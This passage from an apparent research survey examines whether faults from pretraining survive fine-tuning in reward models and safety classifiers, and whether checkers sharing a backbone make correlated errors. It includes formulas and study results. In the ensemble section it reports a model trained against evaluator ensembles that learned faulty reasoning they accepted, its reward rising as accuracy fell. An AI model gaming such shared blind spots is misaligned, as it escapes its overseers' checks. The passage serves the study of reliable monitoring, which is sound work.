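Suppose that pretraining set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1, that the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and that $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. If only the head trains, it settles at $v = 2$, and the model is right for every input. If all the weights train together from $v = 0$ in very small steps, they settle at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2.

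Full fine-tuning changes the features for familiar inputs but not for others, and the head adapts to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. On ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than head-only training on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%). Training the head first and then the whole network did better than either, because a head that already works needs little change in the features. However, full fine-tuning did worse on shifted data only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. If the backbone represents something badly, as some of the frozen image encoders in the robot tests probably did, changing its features may be the only way to improve.

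A third account concerns abilities more than biases. Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin learned layer over abilities that remain intact. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, review evidence on both sides. In one study, fine-tuning on 1,000 well-chosen examples brought out strong abilities in a pretrained model, and so few examples could not have taught those abilities from nothing. Other work found that fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms the model already had. But longer fine-tuning can alter those mechanisms, depending on how hard the task is and how well the model could already do it.

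If the thin-layer account is right for safety components, a fault may remain in a classifier's representations after it disappears from the classifier's verdicts. This fits the classifiers described earlier, which represented shortcuts more clearly after being trained to ignore them.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues ran a more direct test on larger language models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different instruction datasets, each on both datasets, with high-rank LoRA and three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

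Each fine-tuned model received a list of 32 bias scores. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models trained on the same dataset should have similar lists. To compare groupings, the researchers used the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the scores are then averaged over all the models. Grouping by backbone gave 0.104, grouping by dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to LoRA.

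Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The backbone clearly mattered more than the dataset in these tests, but 0.104 is low on a scale that runs to 1, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in design as well as in pretraining data. With a more detailed version of the scores, covering 6,000 individual scenarios, the dataset also had a significant effect.

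One test measured how much the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, both backbones scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After the original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most versions of each backbone still moved in the same direction as before. The backbone passed on a tendency to develop a bias during fine-tuning, as in the Llama and Gemma reward models. Checking the backbone's own outputs for faults would miss this tendency.

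### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA freezes the original weights, so it might be more likely than full fine-tuning to preserve faults. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) found that it was. The study took prompts about gender and sexuality that had previously led to toxic or stereotyped text, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B on harmless completions of them. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. LoRA kept most of them at low ranks and came closer to full fine-tuning at higher ranks.

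Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found that neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning was consistently fairer. Among other tasks, they trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech and compared accuracy across the groups it targeted. LoRA's rank made little difference to fairness. In one image task, LoRA was less fair than full fine-tuning, but this gap disappeared with a stronger backbone.

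Das and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove a fault, so a method that learned less from the data would leave more of the fault. Ding and colleagues instead chose tasks that did not teach fairness, and used settings at which LoRA was as accurate as full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore preserve faults mainly when it hasn't fully learned the task.

The difference in accuracy between full fine-tuning and LoRA can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small safety classifiers of 400 million parameters on 29,095 labelled prompts. At commonly used learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. When they chose both rates by the same search, the scores were 84.1% and 84.4%, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

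*BA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a bias that a chatbot had learned from preference data. When LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, it removed 93% and 84% of the bias on two measures, compared with 90% and 79% for full fine-tuning. When LoRA's rate was forty times that of full fine-tuning, it removed only 72% and 55%. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make LoRA seem less effective than it is.

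The two methods also have similar effects inside a model. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) finds that, under both methods, shifts in a model's representations of social groups are linked to changes in its toxicity towards them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves a detectable trace under both methods, slightly stronger after full fine-tuning.

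Full fine-tuning and LoRA change a model's weights differently. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which the weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. In another study they cite, LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning but added new directions to the weights that were almost unrelated to the pretrained ones. Two classifiers with the same test score may therefore have kept different parts of their backbone.

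The false alarms in the experiments by Alderete and colleagues suggest as much. They tested the classifiers on 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Some of the classifiers were encoders, which read a text in both directions, and others were decoders, which read from left to right. At the commonly used learning rates, the share of harmless prompts flagged was:

| Classifier | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
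|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification head | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Decoder with a classification head | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Decoder that writes a verdict | 66.0% | 45.7% |
| Decoder that writes a verdict and then a reason | 29.1% | 34.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt and no safety training flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless prompts, although it was less accurate than most of the trained classifiers on prompts like those in their training data. The small classifiers probably learned much of their tendency to flag harmless prompts during fine-tuning. The same decoder flagged less than half as many harmless prompts when LoRA fine-tuning also trained it to write a reason. It wrote the reason after the verdict, so the reason could only have helped during training.

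The backbone seems to matter as well. The encoder and decoder had the same pretraining text, tokenizer and number of layers, but the fully fine-tuned encoder raised about half as many false alarms as the decoder with the same kind of head. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 18 points, which makes the smaller differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning hard to interpret.

### When a fault survives

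Most of these results can be explained by whether the fine-tuning data contain counterexamples to the fault. Data can be free of a bias and still contain no counterexamples to it. For example, photographs without people did not contradict the image network's association between people and dogs, and few preference pairs test whether freedom is better than love.

Counterexamples help only if they cover the cues that the model uses. This may be why changing the mix of photographs worked for bags under the eyes, while using equal numbers of men and women in the biographies did not work for occupations. The biographies had many words that hinted at gender, and a classifier could rely on any of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different kinds of model and measures of bias.

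The number of counterexamples needed depends on the fault. A few hundred photographs were enough to correct the earrings fault, but the gap in values between the Llama and Gemma reward models largely closed only with far more preference pairs, few of which concerned those values. A small set of examples aimed at a known fault could therefore do more to correct it than a large general dataset. More data can also introduce faults. Ranjit and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on larger datasets were more likely to acquire new gender associations.

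How much fine-tuning data can fix also depends on the type of fault. It cannot recover text that the tokenizer discards. Teaching a distinction that the backbone barely represents is harder than correcting an unwanted association between features it represents well. Retraining only the last layer can sometimes correct such an association.

Fine-tuning only the last layer sometimes fails to remove a fault inherited from pretraining. When Salman and colleagues planted an artificial pattern in the pretraining images, fine-tuning on balanced data removed the network's reliance on that pattern only if all the layers could change. LoRA can probably correct most of what full fine-tuning can, given a suitable rank and learning rate.

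But changing the weights more is not always safer. Fine-tuning fits the model to the fine-tuning data, and the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe affects inputs outside those data. A safety team that fine-tunes heavily on English chat may correct a fault in English but make the classifier worse in a language it previously handled acceptably. In Kumar and colleagues' image tests, training the head first reduced the change in the features to between a tenth and a hundredth of that under ordinary fine-tuning, and raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by about ten percentage points.

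## Do components built on the same backbone make the same mistakes?

When fine-tuning doesn't remove a fault from a safety component, a second component may still catch what the first one misses. In both Google's proposed system and Anthropic's classifiers, a probe passes doubtful cases to a second stage. Some developers also average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble). But a second component doesn't help on inputs where it makes the same mistake as the first, and two components built on the same backbone may well make the same mistakes.

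### How often two checkers miss the same thing

Suppose two checkers judge a set of false claims. Let $E_i$ be 1 when checker $i$ wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let $p_i$ be the share of the claims that it accepts. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call it false agreement when both checkers accept the same claim.

The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both checkers are wrong, so the rate of false agreement is the average of that product. The covariance of the two errors is this average minus $p_1p_2$. It also equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

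$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap two checkers would have by chance if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The total can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because every shared error is also an error of the better checker.

Take one checker that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%:

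| Error correlation | Both accept the claim | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 5% | 0% |

A moderate correlation thus makes false agreement five times as common without making either checker less accurate. The same formula applies when two classifiers both label an unsafe prompt safe.

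### Copies of one pretrained model

Developers want to use disagreement among an ensemble's members as a warning that the ensemble's score is unreliable. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with reward models fine-tuned from a single pretrained model. The members differed in the random starting weights of their heads and in which human comparisons of summaries they trained on.

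In one test, Gleave and Irving used a separate reward model to supply the labels, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement among an ensemble's members and its error was at most 0.36. Disagreement was also no better than random selection for choosing which comparisons people should label next. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, but had no ensemble of separately pretrained models for comparison.

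In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that share a pretrained backbone with reward models that don't. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a shared collection. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

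On new examples from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest models chose the better summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The differences became clear when each model had to pick the best of 64 summaries written by another language model. This table shows how often two reward models picked the same one:

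| Size of reward model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Random picks would match only 1.6% of the time. The gap between the columns must come from the pretraining run, because all the models had the same preference data and every model appears in both kinds of pair, which rules out the data and differences in accuracy. The gap was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where models from the same run agreed less often.

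The scores suggest that some of this agreement was shared error. The 3-billion-parameter models scored their own picks 2.88 on average, while other models from the same run scored those picks 2.63 and models from other runs scored them 2.35. A developer who used a model from the same run as a second opinion would get too favourable an answer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect of the pretraining run on jailbreaks, and finds that even repeating a run with the same seed removed most of the similarity.

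### Ensembles with different seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues next built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In one, each model came from a different pretraining run. In the other, the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each model add its own constant to the scores for a prompt, so the researchers included a small penalty to keep the scores near a common zero point.

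Each ensemble used its average score to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model then compared the pick with a summary from the same language model without any selection. The picks won this often:

| Size of reward model | Single model | Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
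| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, using separate pretraining runs more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could have shared some of their faults, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison at the largest size with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general-purpose model that had not trained on those data. For summaries, PaLM 2 also favoured the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, but for chatbot replies the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant.

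Some faults survived in both kinds of ensemble. The researchers used the ensembles' scores to train language models by reinforcement learning, and the outputs changed in ways that the preference data did not justify. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot replies, but about half of the replies after training with the separately pretrained ensemble. Three of its five members had the same effect when used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, every ensemble member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

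Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the generated text far from the reward models' training examples, where the models all extrapolate in the same way. Their experiment can't show why the models extrapolate alike, because they all shared the same preference data, tokenizer, design and pretraining text.

Using several general-purpose models as evaluators doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an ensemble's verdicts eventually found faulty styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on maths problems fell.

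### Nine judges with two votes

The value of a larger ensemble depends on the correlation between its members' errors. If $J$ judges each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With independent errors, this shrinks towards zero as judges join. Otherwise it can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. The panel is worth as much as

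$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

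Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. Kohli found that items being hard for everyone explained at most about a third of such shortfalls. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so an item that is easy for people and hard for language models would count as easy. Shared difficulty may therefore explain more than a third.

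Adding judges also doesn't reveal which errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can identify such errors from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge scores a padded answer two points too high. Their scores would be the same if the answer really were two points better and the judges were right. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between judges, so all the judges can agree on a score that is wrong.

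In the same study, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge instead of true quality. When that judge is wrong, all four reward models appear to make the same error, which raises their apparent correlation.

### General-purpose models that agree when wrong

Current models differ in much more than a seed, so one might expect their errors to differ more too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

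| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, two models agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company, after controlling for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often. In the HELM regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more than two average models. A developer who replaces both checkers with more accurate ones from different companies may therefore find that their remaining errors overlap more.

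Some of this agreement may not come from the models' training. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even independent test-takers would agree on wrong answers more often than by chance. The answer key can also be wrong, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such errors in the widely used MMLU-Pro questions. When the key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

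Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, using the judge's own answers as the key. The judges inflated the scores of less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Models from different companies may make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same web text, have similar designs and go through similar training on human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes these explanations after finding error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions. However, those correlations exaggerate how far the models share faults, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

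### One vote per family

If models from one family repeat each other's errors, a panel could give each family a single vote. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tried this with 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. Models' accuracy across questions correlated at an average of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The five models from the Qwen2.5 family could together outvote a better model.

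On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best single model was right but ordinary weighted voting was wrong. Giving each family one vote raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 26%. But it gave weak families as much weight as strong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where both the best model and the majority had been right. Over the whole benchmark, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.5 points on this benchmark and lost 0.6 on another.

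Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on half of inputs, and each pair's errors are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they fail together on 12.5% of inputs. If instead either exactly one checker or all three are wrong on every input, and the four possible cases are equally common, the individual error rates and pairwise correlations are unchanged, but all three fail together on 25% of inputs. If either none or exactly two are wrong on every input, again with four equally common cases, all three never fail together.

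*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 language models tested failed together on 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but the paper found a similar excess on programming tasks. Developers therefore have to count how often a panel of three or more checkers fails together, rather than estimate it from pairwise correlations.

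### Why a different family barely reduced false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to choose a checker from another model family. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. The models had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and the claims came from five datasets, including short factual statements, common misconceptions and film reviews. They compared each model's yes-or-no answers with the predictions of linear probes on its last layer. One type of probe used the difference between the average vectors for true and false claims, and the other used logistic regression.

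| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the error correlation with both kinds of probe. False agreement fell by less than a point with one kind and rose slightly with the other.

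The formula for false agreement explains how this can happen. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the correlation affects only the formula's second term. If both error rates also rise from 20% to 23%, the gain disappears.

Something similar happened in the full comparison. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could be paired only with models from other families, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the other probes, it fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but that difference was no longer significant among models of similar size.

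False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, and the choice of individual models mattered far more than the choice of family. On short factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

Probes had less false agreement than the models' own answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%, when both accepted the same share of claims), almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, so reading the activations did not make two models more independent. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

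### A check that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this for some errors by using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. A pair might be "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, whichever statement is false.

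Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The check finds only these six, so it proves that false agreement is at least 6%. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers look exactly like confident, correct ones. The check doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, because it uses a fact from outside the models' scores, that exactly one statement in each pair is true.

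How much the check finds depends on how often the models contradict themselves. With the models' own answers, it found 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, largely because the models said "yes" too readily. After the researchers corrected for that, it found 30% to 78%. With probes, it found 5% to 77%. A low result is therefore not evidence that two checkers are independent, since they may be wrong without contradicting themselves.

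Many safety components can't contradict themselves in this way. A reward model that gives each response one score can't score A above B and also B above A, so the check would always return zero. The check might work for classifiers that answer written questions. A developer could ask two classifiers whether a request breaks a policy and, separately, whether it complies with the policy, then count the requests for which both classifiers answer "yes" to both questions.

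The probes' confidence can also help find shared errors without labels for the new claims. False agreements were more common where at least one probe was close to its threshold. Ranking the agreed claims by the lower of the two probes' confidences identified false agreements with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe. Reviewing the least confident tenth found false agreements at more than twice the rate of random review. This method would still miss errors that both probes make with high confidence.

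### Does this carry over to safety components?

Kim and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not models fine-tuned as reward models or safety classifiers. Even the probes in Gorbett and colleagues' study were meant to detect true claims, not harmful requests. Fine-tuning could reduce the overlap between two components' mistakes if they learn from different data, or increase it if they learn from the same data. For example, the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* all penalized hedged answers, although their backbones came from three families.

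The T5 experiment is more relevant because it used real reward models, but T5 is small and old by current standards. The experiment also varied only the seed, so it probably understates how much two current model families differ. I know of no published test that fine-tunes safety components from several families on the same data and compares how often they make the same mistakes.

Such a test would matter because many components share a backbone family. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on a Llama 3 model, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Two picked at random from that list would both have had a Llama backbone about a quarter of the time.

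Until then, a developer choosing a second classifier has to measure its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the first classifier's, using the same labelled examples. Suppose the first classifier misses 10% of unsafe prompts. A candidate from the same family misses 5%, with an error correlation of 0.4, and a candidate from another family misses 12%, with a correlation of 0.25. Adding the same-family candidate leaves 3.1% of unsafe prompts undetected, while adding the other leaves 3.6%. The same-family candidate is the better choice here, even though it shares more of its errors with the first classifier.

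## Does choosing or repairing the backbone help?

Adding a second component leaves the first one's faults in place. A developer can also choose a different backbone, or repair the backbone before building on it.

### Forty backbones, one dataset

The broadest test of backbone choice is *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (EMNLP 2025), which trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. It used the same small collection of responses each time but tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone, so a backbone was less likely to do badly just because the settings suited another one.

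They trained each backbone in two ways. One used preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. The other, called regression, used ratings of each response for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. If $h$ is the vector for the final token, the regression model's score is

$$r(x,y) = m^{\top}(W^{\top}h),$$

where $W^{\top}h$ is the list of predicted ratings and $m$ sets how much each rating counts. Training fits the backbone and $W$ to the ratings, and the researchers then chose the $m$ that ranked a separate set of preference pairs most accurately. Every rating is a fixed target, so regression also determines how answers to different prompts should compare, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open. The study tested only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether regression reduces the shifts in score between languages or dialects.

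The researchers sorted the 40 backbones into three groups by size. The best backbone in each group beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3 to 14 percentage points on RewardBench.

The largest gain from switching backbones came with the Bradley-Terry loss, where Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6% and Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9%. The Llama version had barely learned the task, since guessing gives 50%, and it has about half as many parameters as Gemma. Among backbones with more than 6 billion parameters, the best alternative beat Llama 3.1 8B by 7.4 points with the Bradley-Terry loss and 4.9 points with regression.

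### Can ordinary benchmarks identify a good backbone?

The experiments took about 4,500 hours of GPU time, so a cheaper way to choose would be useful. The researchers compared reward-model accuracy with the backbones' results on more than 30 ordinary benchmarks. Several had correlations of 0.8 or more with it. But a benchmark can reach a high correlation by separating weak models from strong ones, while a developer needs to find the best few. The researchers therefore also measured coverage,

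$$C(k) = \frac{|T_{\text{benchmark}}(k) \cap T_{\text{reward}}(k)|}{k},$$

where each $T(k)$ is the set of the $k$ best models by that measure. If a benchmark's top five includes two of the five best backbones for reward models, its coverage is 0.4. Coverage was fairly low at the top of the ranking even for the best benchmark, ANLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another.

A formula that combined four benchmarks with the number of parameters did better, raising coverage by an average of 18% for the top five to ten models. The benchmarks covered coding, instruction-following and toxic language. The researchers seem to have measured this gain on the same 40 models they used to fit the formula, so it would probably be smaller for new backbones.

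### Does higher accuracy mean fewer blind spots?

RewardBench averages four categories, one of which is safety. Backbones with high averages usually did well on safety too, but not always, and the results depended heavily on the training method:

| Backbone | Regression, average | Regression, safety | Bradley-Terry, average | Bradley-Terry, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 88.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
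| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 87.8 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Falcon3 7B | 82.7 | 89.7 | 58.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.8 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 87.7 | 56.9 | 50.8 |

Falcon3 7B had the highest safety score of all 40 backbones when trained with regression, and nearly the lowest when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The low score can't be due to information missing from the backbone, since the same backbone supported good safety judgements with regression. The researchers found Bradley-Terry training less stable, and the small dataset may have made this worse.

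Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used more preference data and a harder test, in which the reward model has to pick the best of four answers in most categories. They trained 120 reward models with different backbones, data and settings. These are the best ones for five backbones, all trained on the same combined data:

| Backbone | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
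| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (Llama 3.1 8B with Ai2's instruction tuning) | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had the highest average and the lowest safety score. Its maths score was higher than that of a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so some strengths carry over from the backbone. Its weakness on safety is harder to trace to a cause. Another Qwen-based reward model, trained only on the Tulu preference data, scored 88.0 on safety after one pass through the data and 78.4 after two, while its average rose from 63.4 to 63.7. A developer who chose the version with the higher average would have lost almost ten points on safety.

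A safety score is an average, so it can hide blind spots such as the Skywork model's leniency towards answers in Ukrainian. Neither backbone comparison tested dialects, unusual spellings or values such as agency and communion, so neither shows whether a more accurate backbone has fewer blind spots in those areas.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, tended to produce worse chatbots when used for training.

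### Reward models and their own family

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text from their own model family. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, had each reward model rank the answers, and compared the rankings by backbone. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Llama and Qwen also tended to favour answers from their own families.

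The RewardBench 2 test found a slight but statistically significant preference inherited from the backbone, which remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. *One Bias After Another* found no consistent preference for the backbone's own style, but it compared only five reward models, and their preference data varied. The RewardBench 2 test is therefore better evidence. The preference data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's data, which include answers written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more.

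A shared backbone may nevertheless help in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning, then measured its average score on nine tasks. It started at 54.1. They also tested how well each reward model could pick the best of 16 answers without any further training of the chatbot:

| Reward model's backbone and data | RewardBench 2 | Picking from 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
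|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data, least accurate settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The most accurate reward model was also the best at picking answers, but training Tulu on its scores hardly helped. Training with a much less accurate reward model built on Tulu raised the average across nine tasks by about six points. The reward models did not score those tasks, so inflated rewards for familiar text can't explain the difference.

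Only three of the reward models came from Llama Instruct, and the team trained only one chatbot. All 17 reward models also used Tulu's tokenizer, because a different one would have complicated the training. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the drop in performance came from a difference in later training. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a reward model from another family, such as Qwen.

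### Training and checking call for different backbones

Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the published reward model. That may give better training results, but it also gives the reward model and the chatbot the same pretraining. If neither represents a dialect well, the chatbot can write poor answers in that dialect without losing reward. The T5 experiments showed a related problem, in which reward models from the same pretraining run gave overly high scores to the outputs the others selected.

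Switching to another instruction-tuned version of the same base model would be a poor compromise, because it reduced the benefit of training in the RewardBench 2 experiment and could leave any faults from the shared pretraining in place. It seems more promising to train with a closely related reward model and check the result with a component from another family, provided the checker is accurate enough. RewardBench 2 did not measure whether the trained chatbots shared their reward models' mistakes, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

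### Correcting a backbone before reusing it

If no available backbone is good enough, a developer can try to repair one. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one repair could benefit several classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a labelled dataset while penalizing the unwanted behaviour. They then replaced the classification head and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without the penalty.

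One goal was to stop hate-speech classifiers from flagging harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. For each identity term $w$ in a text $x$, Jin and colleagues measured its influence $\phi(w,x)$, which is how much the model's prediction changes when the term is removed. The first round of training minimized

$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the remaining bias, they took the gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. They did this on 77,000 sentences made from templates. Lower scores are better:

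| Final training data | No first round | First round without penalty | First round with penalty | Penalty in final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
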